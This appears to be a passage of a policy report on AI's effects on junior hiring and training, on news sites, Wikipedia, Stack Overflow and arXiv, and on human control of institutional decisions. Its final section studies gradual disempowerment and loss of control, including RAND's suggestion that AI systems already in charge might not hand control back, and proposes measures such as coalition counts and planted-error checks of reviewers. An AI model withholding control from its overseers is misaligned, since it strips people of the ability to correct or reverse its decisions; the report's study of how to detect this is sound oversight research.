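The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, published the most widely quoted contrary study in October 2025. In an article for Brookings, its researchers said they had examined how the mix of occupations changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. They found that it was broadly stable. beSpacific's summary in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) reports that the mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that this had started before AI came into wide use, and that exposure to AI had no visible relationship with employment or unemployment.

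This is good evidence against mass job loss, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues also do not find. It is much weaker evidence about training, because the mix of occupations stays the same if a firm hires a 45-year-old programmer where it would once have hired a 23-year-old.

Studies of young people's unemployment are more relevant. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined the summer of 2026, when they expected any effect of AI to be easiest to see. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 did not jump compared with earlier summers, and did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. The conclusion held when they included people who wanted a job but were not looking for one. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over three years for both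 young graduates and non-graduates. Since non-graduates are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI, the institute doubts that AI is the cause.

Unemployment figures don't count a graduate who wanted to be an analyst and now works in a shop, but that graduate is as much of a loss to the training pipeline as one who can't find work. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI. Their initial earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

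Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a commentary for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, reports that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among the young. Workers in these occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, but they are not losing jobs any faster.

Meng and Chen make the most useful objection, because they accept that the decline is real but question whether it is new. Using government data by industry, they estimate that young people's employment in AI-exposed industries fell by about 16% by late 2025, relative to other industries and to older workers. The same comparison shows falls of 15% to 18% during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, long before generative AI. Young people's employment in these industries may simply fall more whenever firms hire less.

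In both earlier episodes, older workers in exposed industries lost jobs too, but this time their employment seems to have held steady or risen slightly. There has also been no recession since 2022. Meng and Chen conclude that their data neither show that AI caused the decline nor rule it out as a cause.

### Studies that use records of actual AI use

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, publishes data on the tasks people use Claude for. This data helps address the weakness of exposure scores, which estimate where people could use AI but not where they have adopted it.

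Brynjolfsson and colleagues used these data to separate occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to Claude from those where they mostly work with it. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 points lower for each additional standard deviation of automation. This association was weaker among older workers. Collaborative use was not associated with job losses. This is the best evidence that AI plays some part, because higher interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce the same pattern. It is still a correlation, and people may hand over whole tasks most readily in occupations that were already becoming more routine.

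According to *Anthropic Study Finds No AI Job Losses Yet* (Hisokawa, 2026), Anthropic's economists reported in March 2026 that hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds into occupations highly exposed to AI had dropped by roughly 14% since before ChatGPT, but that unemployment had not risen systematically. The company has a commercial interest in how people see AI's effects, but its result is similar to Stanford's.

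*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, used Anthropic's data and found no effect on employment but slower growth in real wages, mainly among the lowest paid. It compared whole occupations, so the averages could easily have hidden a fall in employment among the youngest workers. The wage result is harder to reconcile with the payroll study, which found that base pay hardly changed.

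Research on individual firms is just as divided. Meng and Chen describe an American study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who found slower junior hiring at firms that adopted AI, and a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, who found no such decline. Baird and colleagues linked the coding assistant Copilot to more hiring of entry-level software engineers.

### Why layoff counts are a weak measure

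HRD America reported in December that US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, though payrolls fell by 6,000. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the more than 1.5 million people US employers normally lay off or dismiss each month.

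Employers have reasons to overstate or understate AI's role in job cuts. A company that cuts staff because sales are poor may prefer to tell investors that it is becoming more efficient with AI. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, quoted by Fairlie and Wu, calls AI a convenient scapegoat, although he invests in AI companies and has his own reasons to play down job losses. Other companies may avoid mentioning AI because they fear bad publicity.

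The total number of job cuts attributed to AI also depends on which categories it includes. In figures reprinted by AllMind, the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas attributed 17,375 job cuts in the first nine months of 2025 to AI and another 20,219 to "technological updates", which may include AI. Adding the second category more than doubles the total.

SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in which about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. Across a workforce of around 160 million, that would be nearly 5 million people, more than twenty times Goldman's figure. This estimate is uncertain because it rests on only about 40 respondents, and laid-off workers may not know the real reason they lost their jobs.

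The California AI-Unemployment Tracker (2026) avoids the problem of stated motives by using unemployment insurance claims. But new graduates usually can't claim, because they have no earnings record. Layoff counts also leave them out, because a firm that stops hiring beginners without dismissing anyone adds nothing to the number of AI layoffs.

### Four candidate indicators

The junior hiring share is the proportion of new hires who are beginners. Promotion rates show how many juniors move up. Trainee posts are jobs that include formal training, and time to competence is how long a new employee takes to work unsupervised. The table applies the five-part test to each measure.

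| | Junior hiring share | Promotion rate | Trainee posts | Time to competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measures the supply of skill | Entry only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Results by group and place | Available | Possible with payroll data | Some professions | Missing |
| Exposure paired with outcomes | Available | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Independent access | Partial | Payroll firms hold the data | Some public counts | Employers hold the data |
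| Trigger set in advance | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |

The junior hiring share is the closest to being ready. Government data already cover hires by age and industry, and the Stanford dashboard shows young people's employment by occupation with little delay. Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard* reports that in July 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in jobs highly exposed to AI was 3% lower than a year earlier, the 34th straight month of decline. Outsiders can download the results by occupation but not the underlying records. Age is also an imperfect substitute for experience, since a 40-year-old who changes careers is a beginner too.

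Promotion rates could be badly misleading on their own. Suppose a firm with 100 juniors promotes 10 a year, then cuts hiring until it has 50 juniors and promotes 8 a year. The promotion rate has risen from 10% to 16%, but the firm is producing fewer experienced people. The number of promotions is a better indicator than the rate. ADP could probably count promotions, because it has already studied what happens to workers' pay when they move to jobs that require more preparation (ADP, 2025). The evidence is reassuring for blue-collar and service jobs, which AI affects least. ADP's chief economist, Nela Richardson, told Fortune (2026) that promotion in those jobs continues at the same rate as for earlier generations.

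The number of trainee posts gives the earliest warning, since employers often set it a year or more before anyone starts. American hospitals offer medical residencies through a national matching scheme that publishes the number of places, and the US Department of Labor counts registered apprentices. But many of those apprentices are in construction. Programming and customer service, where the payroll records show large falls, mostly have no formal trainee status. A rise in the total number of apprentices could therefore hide a fall in training for jobs like these.

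Time to competence would show whether AI is making up for lower hiring by helping people learn faster, though faster learning can't make up for very much. If the imaginary profession permanently cut hiring by 20%, its experienced membership would eventually fall from 30,000 to 24,000. Training people in eight years instead of ten would raise that only to 25,600. The measure would also need two versions, because a trainee who works well with AI may be unable to tell when it is wrong. Employers could test this by planting errors in an AI's work and asking trainees to find them. The main US household survey of employment does not measure any of this.

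No government seems to have attached a trigger to any of these measures. Anthropic published a policy framework in June 2026 with three tiers that depend on the unemployment rate, according to Digital Applied (2026). Those tiers might suit mass job loss, but unemployment could stay at 4% while a profession stopped training new workers. A better trigger would be specific to an occupation. For example, a government could promise to pay part of trainees' wages in any occupation where the number of new entrants stays 30% below its 2018–19 level for two years and promotions are also falling.

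### A real harm or a repeat of Blinder's error

Exposed occupations as a whole are still growing, so anyone who uses exposure scores to predict mass unemployment is so far repeating Blinder's mistake. The narrower warning about young workers has already proved more accurate than his, because young people's employment in AI-exposed jobs has clearly fallen behind.

The next general recovery in hiring should be the best test of whether AI is causing the decline. If firms start hiring beginners again in exposed occupations, the decline was probably a slump like those after 2001 and 2008, and a few small cohorts will do little lasting damage. If they hire experienced people in those occupations but still few beginners, AI becomes a much more likely cause. If AI is the cause, the gap between experienced and beginner hiring should be widest at the firms that use it most. In the payroll records,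 the decline is sharpest in the states that use Claude most, but those states differ in many other ways.

Even that would show only that fewer people were entering the profession. To establish that the profession was losing its supply of experts, researchers would also need to find both fewer promotions in national data and no sign that young people were learning the same skills at smaller firms or learning them faster.

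There is still time to detect the harm. Suppose, far too pessimistically, that exposed professions had stopped hiring beginners at the start of 2024. On the earlier assumptions, they would have to resume by mid-2031 to avoid losing more than a quarter of their experienced members. If legislators needed three years to pass a law, the warning would have to come by mid-2028. The actual fall in hiring is much smaller, so the detection window is probably longer. But a data series on promotions or training that starts in 2027 would cover only a year or so by mid-2028, which is a good reason to begin collecting it before it is clear how much of the decline is due to AI.

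## AI and the institutions that produce shared knowledge

Wikipedia, news sites and programmers' forums depend on newcomers, who first arrive as readers. AI systems answer questions using what these institutions have published, so fewer people visit the original pages. There is good evidence that AI takes readers away, but much less evidence that it has reduced the supply of reliable knowledge. The clearest case so far is Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, where the number of new questions has fallen by more than half. Scientific publishing has the opposite problem, because AI makes papers so easy to write that the volunteers who check them can't keep up.

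### How losing readers could mean losing knowledge

In May 2024 Google began showing American users AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, above its ordinary search results. The summaries draw on other people's pages, and a reader who finds the answer in a summary may not open any of them. Many of those pages depend on visitors. News sites earn advertising and subscription revenue from them, and Wikipedia finds its volunteer editors and donors among them. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) describes a possible feedback loop, in which losing readers weakens the incentive to write and maintain the pages that the summaries depend on. The study measured only the first step, the loss of readers.

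Newspapers lost their advertising through a similar sequence.

| Step | Local newspapers | Websites that AI draws on |
|---|---|---|
| What supported the work | Advertisers who wanted readers | Readers who brought income, edits or donations |
| What the rival offered | Free listings, without any reporting | An answer, without a visit |
| What fell first | Classified revenue | Visits from search engines |
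| What would fall next | Newsroom jobs | Reporters, new editors, new answers |
| What looks healthy for years | Number of papers | Number of pages online |

Unlike Craigslist, which had no use for newspapers' reporting, AI companies need up-to-date web pages and so have a reason to pay for them. But each would rather its competitors paid, much as each employer would rather others trained beginners.

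Earlier services that used publishers' work often helped the publishers. When Google News closed in Spain, Spanish publishers lost traffic because its links had been sending them readers. AI Overviews also contain links, so Google could reasonably argue that they would send publishers readers too.

### What AI summaries do to clicks

So far, the links in AI answers have not made up for the website visits those answers displace. In ProMarket, Agarwal (2026) and a co-author describe a randomised experiment they ran in early 2026. More than 1,000 people installed a browser extension that either left Google unchanged or removed AI Overviews as each page loaded. Over two weeks, the appearance of an AI Overview cut clicks on ordinary results by 39.8% and raised searches without any click by 34.5%. Clicks on sponsored links did not change, and people searched as often as before. Google therefore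 has little immediate financial reason to remove AI Overviews.

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analysed the browsing records of a panel of users and found that they clicked on a source cited in an AI Overview in about 1% of visits.

These effects apply only when an AI Overview appears, which happens on roughly 18% of Google searches, according to outside audits from 2025 cited by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan. If those searches would otherwise have produced as many clicks as any others, the total loss is about 0.18 × 39.8%, or 7% of ordinary clicks. The share of searches with an AI Overview varies by topic, so a site that mainly answers factual questions could lose far more. The calculation also excludes people who ask a chatbot and never open Google.

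### News sites were losing readers before AI Overviews

In 2025 the Medill Local News Initiative reported that traffic to 100 of the largest American newspapers had fallen by more than 45% in four years, using data from the analytics firm Comscore. Its 2026 report gives a 50% drop for local newspapers' websites, again over four years, according to Editor and Publisher's *Medill releases 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026). The two four-year periods overlap but start from different traffic levels, so the change from 45% to 50% does not mean that traffic fell by another five points.

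AI Overviews can explain only part of either figure. They existed for little more than the last year of the first window. That window began during the pandemic, and The Gazette notes that people seeking information had inflated the earlier numbers. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) describes a downward shift in news traffic after early 2023, more than a year before Google launched AI Overviews in May 2024. After the launch, visits from search fell, but so did direct visits, which include those by people who type in a site's address and so never see an AI Overview on the way. Some of those readers may have switched to chatbots, and others may have lost interest in the news or moved to video and social media.

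More recent data show the decline continuing. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a survey of large publishers in which the median site had 10% fewer visits from Google over eight weeks in mid-2025 than a year earlier. Culpepper's *Traffic is declining for local newspapers* (2026) found that the most-visited local papers had less traffic in July, August and September 2026 than a year earlier. Visits to PennLive, in Harrisburg, fell from about 12.5 million in August 2025 to 8.2 million in August 2026.

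Monthly visits are a noisy measure, though. PennLive's visits rose 78% from July to August. The Cape Coral Breeze, a Florida weekly, more than doubled its traffic in August with a readers' poll on local businesses, and Cornell University's student paper gained a million visits in September by breaking one big story. Visit counts also combine poll voters with regular readers, though only regular readers are likely to subscribe.

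Business Insider laid off 21% of its staff after its search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. That period begins seven months before ChatGPT's release, so AI is unlikely to account for the whole fall.

### Wikipedia has lost readers, but perhaps not editors

Wikipedia offers a better test because its traffic data are public and the same article often exists in several languages. Google did not show AI Overviews by default in the European Union until early 2025, so Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compared traffic to about 500,000 English articles with traffic to their German versions, before and after May 2024.

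| Average search visits per article per month | December 2023 – April 2024 | May – December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |

If visits to the English articles had fallen at the same rate as visits to the German ones, they would have averaged about 3,764. They actually averaged 5.45% less, and that difference is the estimated effect of AI Overviews. A similar comparison with French articles gives 4.82%. Together the estimates imply about 100 million fewer visits a month. Visits to the German articles fell by most of the same percentage as visits to the English ones, perhaps because the later period includes the summer, so anyone looking only at the English articles would have overestimated the effect of AI about threefold.

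Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If all the lost readers were American, American search traffic fell by about 13%. The true figure may be lower, because Google introduced AI Overviews in other countries later in 2024.

The estimate assumes that English and German traffic would have moved in parallel without AI, and the study has only five earlier months in which to check this. The result stays statistically significant as long as any later divergence is no more than 40% of the largest monthly divergence seen in that earlier period, which is a fairly narrow margin. Using Japanese articles as the comparison raises the estimated loss to 16.5%, though over a shorter period and with a very different readership. Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* that Google disputes the study's measure of visits. The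 study provides convincing evidence of a loss but weaker evidence of its exact size.

The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, reported in October 2025 that human page views were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise* explains that traffic which looked human had surged around May 2025, but much of it came from bots built to avoid detection. The Foundation found the decline only after reclassifying its data from March to August. Bots of all kinds made more than 88 billion page views in 2025, according to the Pew Research Center. The Foundation attributes the drop to AI and to young people's use of social video, but its before-and-after comparison can't show how much each contributed.

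The Wikimedia Foundation also warned that fewer visits could mean fewer volunteers and donors, in a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*. There is some evidence for this. After mainland China blocked the Chinese-language Wikipedia in 2005, Xiaoquan Zhang and Feng Zhu found that editors elsewhere, who could still use the site, cut their contributions by more than 40%, apparently because they had lost much of their audience. But they lost those readers overnight, and a 5% loss might have almost no effect.

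The number of active editors on English Wikipedia, usually defined as people who make at least five edits in a month, fell from about 51,000 in 2007 to about 31,000 in 2013, even though readership was growing. This suggests that readership is not the main constraint on editing. Researchers blamed the decline on stricter rules and automated tools that rejected newcomers' first edits. Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that after ChatGPT's release, articles resembling its answers lost more readers than other articles did, but their evidence of reduced editing was weaker.

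### Stack Overflow and the value of a repeated question

On Stack Overflow, programmers post problems and other programmers answer them in public. New questions peaked at roughly 200,000 a month in 2014 and had halved by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. By the end of 2024 there were about 25,000 a month. The earlier decline had other causes, including strict moderators who closed repeated questions and an archive that already contained answers to most of the common ones.

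To isolate ChatGPT's effect, Maria del Rio-Chanona and two colleagues compared Stack Overflow in a 2024 article with similar sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics. They estimated that activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25% relative to these sites within six months of ChatGPT's release. Other upheavals among Russia's programmers in those years do not explain the similar gap with the mathematics forums.

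Del Rio-Chanona and her colleagues found that the decline in posting went beyond questions that someone had already answered, which beginners can take to ChatGPT without anyone else losing anything. Experienced users cut their posting about as much as beginners, and the average post received much the same feedback as before. When average quality stays the same, fewer posts still means fewer useful ones. If 300 of every 1,000 posts are useful and the total falls from 1,000 to 750, 75 useful posts are lost.

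In the same year, Gordon Burtch, Dokyun Lee and Zhichen Chen found that newer users were especially likely to leave, so the two studies disagree about who left. If mostly newcomers left, the site is losing the people who would have become its next experts.

Programmers may still be better off. AI can read a program's documentation and source code and test its own solutions, so it may no longer need the forum's answers. Losing the forum would matter most for new or obscure faults that no manual describes. When a programmer solves one of these in a private chat, the AI company may keep a record of the solution, but other programmers can't find or correct it.

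AI does not harm all forums. Burtch and his colleagues found no comparable decline in programming communities on Reddit, a large discussion site. A 2026 study cited by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found that Reddit communities gained comments and commenters after exposure to AI Overviews. The summaries often link to Reddit, which has a data-sharing agreement with Google. Many people also go to Reddit for conversation, which a summary does not replace.

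### Scientific review and the cost of cheap text

arXiv is the largest preprint server, a site where researchers post papers before peer review. Volunteer moderators check whether each submission is a genuine piece of research. Writing a paper used to take enough work to limit how many they received. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives these monthly totals:

| Month | Submissions | Average annual growth since the previous row |
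|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 | |
| September 2024 | 20,569 | 10% |
| September 2026 | 40,363 | 40% |

At its earlier growth rate, arXiv would have received about 24,700 papers in September 2026, but it received about 15,700 more. Some of the additional papers are probably good ones that AI helped researchers finish sooner. arXiv allows authors to use AI if they disclose it, but it reports more thin, narrow papers, more dense AI-written ones, and more authors who split one study into several papers.

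A hypothetical server shows how this affects everyone else. It receives 1,000 papers a month, 900 of them sound, and its moderators spend half an hour on each paper.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Sound papers | 900 | 1,100 |
| Hours needed | 500 | 1,000 |
| Minutes of checking per sound paper | 33 | 55 |

Science has gained 200 sound papers, but moderation takes twice as many hours. If the volunteers can still give only 500 hours, they must either halve the time they spend on each paper or leave half the papers waiting. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that a fairly small proportion of authors were using a disproportionate share of moderators' time, and that good papers could wait for days or weeks as a result.

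arXiv responded in stages. In late 2025 it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science, in January 2026 it began requiring new authors to find an established author to endorse them, and in May it announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-generated work. On 1 October it limited each author to two new papers a month, as a stopgap while it looks for a better system.

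Submissions then reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October has an extra day, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%. The total is also a poor test of the cap, which restricts a small group of prolific authors and doesn't discourage anyone else from submitting a paper. A better test would be whether moderators now have more time for each submission.

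There is some direct evidence that quality has fallen. ChatAI describes a Columbia University study, published in *The Lancet*, that checked 2.5 million biomedical papers for references to works that do not exist. The researchers found such references in one paper in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the opening weeks of 2026. The rate rose tenfold, but more than 99.6% of the 2026 papers had no invented references. Invented references are easy for software to detect, but plausible analyses of data that nobody collected are not, so the study could greatly understate the number of bad papers. On the other hand, some of the papers it counted could be sound apart from careless bibliographies.

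### Can AI companies replace the lost support?

The Wikimedia Foundation now charges companies such as Google and Meta for their heavy use of its articles and limits access for some automated collectors, according to *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026). Stack Overflow signed agreements with Google and OpenAI in 2024. The same year, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a deal between OpenAI and the newspaper's owner, News Corp, could be worth more than $250 million over five years. That is about $50 million a year, or roughly 0.5% of News Corp's annual revenue.

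Such deals favour large publishers, which have big archives and can afford to sue. A rural weekly has little bargaining power because an AI company would not lose much without its articles. Money is also only a partial substitute for readers. It can pay for a reporter, but Wikipedia and arXiv rely on volunteers, and paying the Wikimedia Foundation does not by itself attract an editor who knows about medieval Hungary.

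Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan suggest several remedies, including payments based on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. The formula pays each source the average amount it adds across every order in which the sources could be combined. Suppose an answer is worth 6 cents if it uses only a newspaper report, 2 cents if it uses only an encyclopedia article and 10 cents if it uses both. The report adds 6 cents if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, so the newspaper earns their average, 7 cents, and the encyclopedia earns the remaining 3.

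The formula divides money sensibly between sources that complement each other, but it handles copying badly. If a second website repeats the newspaper's report and the AI system uses both versions, each adds 6 cents when it is counted first and nothing when it is counted second. The formula therefore pays them 3 cents each, although only the newspaper sent someone to the meeting. A payment scheme meant to support reporting would need to identify who published the facts first.

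### Which measures would move first

The table applies the five-part test to current data. The measure in its first row would probably be the earliest to show that an institution was losing its ability to produce knowledge, rather than losing its audience.

| | News sites | Wikipedia | Stack Overflow | arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest measure | Revenue per reporter | New editors who stay | First-time answerers | Moderator hours per submission |
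| Does anyone publish it? | Not nationally | Partly, every month | Outsiders can calculate it | No |
| Results by group and place | By site | By language | By topic | Submissions by subject |
| Exposure paired with outcomes | Missing | Occasional studies | Occasional studies | Missing |
| Independent access | Commercial estimates of visits | Public | Public | Submission counts only |
| Trigger set in advance | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |

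Revenue per reporter, like a promotion rate, can mislead because layoffs raise it. Suppose a newspaper with 40 reporters earns $4 million, or $100,000 per reporter. Its revenue then falls to $3.2 million, or $80,000 per reporter. If the owner dismisses 10 reporters, the ratio rises to about $107,000 and the newspaper looks healthier than it did at the start. Dividing revenue by the original 40 reporters avoids this problem. Publishers would have to supply the figures, ideally with income that depends on search listed separately.

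The Wikimedia Foundation publishes monthly counts of new and active editors, and outsiders can use its editing records to work out how many newcomers return. AI may distort these counts, as bots distorted the page views, because one person can use it to run many accounts or make many trivial edits. Counting only newcomers whose edits survive for a few months would remove some of the fakes but delay the warning. Researchers could then check whether newcomer numbers are falling fastest on the articles whose content AI summaries reproduce best. The same approach would work for first-time answerers on Stack Overflow.

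arXiv's September submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, or about 22 for every 100 papers. This is the closest available figure for the burden on arXiv, but one month's data cannot show whether that burden is growing. Moderators could record their time on a random sample of papers, which would take little effort and show whether the cap was working.

arXiv is also the institution best placed to set a trigger, because it controls its own rules and was able to impose a cap within a month of a record total. It could announce, for example, that the limit will tighten automatically whenever the typical wait for moderation exceeds a week, and loosen again once the backlog clears. Local newspapers have no equivalent power over Google, so a trigger for them would depend on outside money.

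## AI and human control of institutional decisions

Governments, companies and hospitals are handing more of their decisions to AI, usually because it is faster, cheaper or more accurate. Some researchers fear that many small handovers could add up to a permanent loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture, which they call gradual disempowerment. Nobody has shown that this is happening, and critics think people would resist long before the process was complete. Whether an institution's staff could still do the work without AI is a narrower question and easier to test, but the few studies of it disagree.

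### Why institutions serve people

The argument Jan Kulveit and colleagues set out in 2025 starts from the idea that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials, soldiers and, in democracies, voters. Songs, news and political ideas spread only if people make them and pass them on. Each kind of dependence gives people some power, because they can strike, leave or vote for someone else.

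AI could remove this dependence one job at a time. A company replaces some staff because software costs less, and its competitors have to do the same. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, so the government comes to rely on taxing the profits of AI companies. If taxes on wages and workers' spending provide 80% of the government's revenue, a strike by half the workforce costs it about 40% of its revenue. If they provide only 20%, the same strike costs it about 10%, and the government can more easily ignore the strike.

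Voters could in principle use the state to protect their jobs, but Kulveit and colleagues expect strong pressure on the state to do the opposite. Companies that profit from replacing workers with AI can spend some of that profit on lobbying and influencing public opinion, and friendlier laws then let them replace more workers. AI would also produce more of what people read and watch, which could make the change seem normal. People who lose influence in the economy would therefore find it harder to defend their influence in politics and culture.

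*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humanity has no central authority that could lose control at a particular moment. Humanity would instead gradually lose control through many separate decisions to delegate, each of which may be sensible. The paper also argues that society has been resilient because its parts tend to fail in different ways. If thousands of offices rely on the same few AI models, they could all make the same mistake at once.

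The argument is weakest on voting. Retired people supply little labour, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Democracies could do the same for a whole population without jobs. For the argument to hold, elections would also have to stop constraining governments, for example because AI had replaced the officials and police who might otherwise refuse an unlawful order.

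### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique from the Czech Academy of Sciences, that scenarios like this one contain only feedback that makes matters worse. In them, the public mostly looks on while it loses power. Jedlička finds this implausible because disruptive technology has often provoked organised resistance. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. The workers AI threatens today are often skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise. He also doubts that the loss of power would be the same everywhere, because the United States, China and the European Union regulate AI differently.

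His historical examples offer only limited reassurance. The British government suppressed the Luddites, and the machines stayed. Hollywood's writers won limits on AI use after a 2023 strike, but they had leverage because studios still needed them to write scripts. If Kulveit is right, this kind of leverage will disappear, so resistance would have the best chance early on, when the harm is hardest to see.

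Jedlička accepts that disempowerment could proceed gradually for a long time before unrest interrupts it, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. He makes a good case that disempowerment isn't inevitable, but he doesn't estimate how likely resistance is to prevent it.

### Taking decisions back

People can delegate a decision and still keep control of it. For example, a city that lets software issue parking fines can cancel the contract. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as disempowered only if they permanently lose the means of restoring their influence, so its definition excludes dependence and temporary delegation. The paper uses separate quantities for the influence people have now and the probability that they will keep or regain it.

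People can sign off on every decision an AI makes and still be unable to do the work without it. In a hypothetical example, AI reads every scan alone at Northside hospital, but the radiologists practise on old scans each week. At Southside hospital, a radiologist signs every AI report, but none of the radiologists can still read a scan unaided. Southside appears to have more human control, but only Northside could manage if the AI failed tomorrow.

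In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the American research organisation, gives three reasons why people might be unable to take back control from AI: systems already in charge might not return it, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from many connected decisions would be complex and costly. The last two are the familiar problems of lost skill and entrenchment.

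Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that an institution always dealing with a crisis moves its analysts and planners to urgent work, and so loses the people who could challenge the AI's recommendations. Rebuilding their expertise then has to compete for money with AI systems that are already running. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as procedures for contesting decisions. The simulation contains no real-world data and assumes that AI far beyond today's already allocates public resources, so these timelines are not useful forecasts. The mechanism is still plausible, and researchers could look for it now by counting how many staff can do the work without AI.

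### Counting who can decide

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, propose a way to measure the loss of human control. They use the concept of a decisive coalition from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A decisive coalition is a set of participants who can settle a group's choice if they agree. On a five-member committee that decides by majority, any three members form a decisive coalition. Such a coalition is minimal because it could not decide if any of its members left.

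In their model, people can lose influence by three routes:

- **Human disenfranchisement:** fewer people take part in decisions.
- **AI enfranchisement:** AI systems gain a say in decisions.
- **AI agenda control:** AI systems shape which options people get to consider.

Moon and Boudreaux track these changes by measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. The five-member committee has ten minimal coalitions, one for each way to choose three of its members. The table shows what happens as AI systems replace people.

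| AI members | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

On a five-person committee that decides by majority vote, any three people can pass a decision, which gives ten possible all-human majorities. Replacing one person with an AI eliminates six of them, though people still hold four of the five seats. With two AI members, the three remaining people can decide without AI only if they all agree. With three, the two remaining people need an AI vote to pass anything, and the AI members can pass anything they all agree on. Someone who counted only human seats would see a steady decline and miss that most of the all-human majorities disappeared with the first replacement.

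The minimal coalitions have three members in every row, so their size does not distinguish the rows. Their size would fall if the committee removed two people without replacing them, because any two of the remaining three could then decide.

Moon and Boudreaux also describe an end state in which a single minimal coalition decides everything. Identifying a loss of human control requires checking who belongs to that coalition as well as counting coalitions. Five people who require unanimity also have only one minimal coalition, which contains all of them.

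### When people approve whatever AI proposes

Suppose a committee of five people is choosing a head teacher by majority vote. An AI system reduces 40 applicants to a shortlist of three, and the members vote on those. Any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten such coalitions and all are human, but none of them can appoint any of the other 37 applicants. An auditor could detect this limit by checking which coalitions could appoint each of the original 40. The auditor would need a record of the rejected applicants, which the committee may never have seen.

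Counting coalitions can't detect a committee whose members could reject the AI's proposals but never do. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision AI handles. RAND has not published figures for any of these, and override rates would be hard to interpret. The table shows four hypothetical reviewers who each receive 1,000 recommendations.

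| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones overridden | Right ones overridden | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50 | 40 | 10 | 5% |
| Overrides at random | 50 | 2 or 3 | 47 or 48 | 5% |
| Careful, with better AI | 10 | 8 | 10 | 1.8% |
| Approves everything, with better AI | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

A careful reviewer who catches 80% of an AI's mistakes can have the same override rate as one who overrides at random and catches only 5%. If the AI improves, the careful reviewer's override rate can fall by almost two-thirds even if the reviewer stays just as alert. Planting errors and counting how many the reviewer catches, as with trainees, would be more informative than the override rate.

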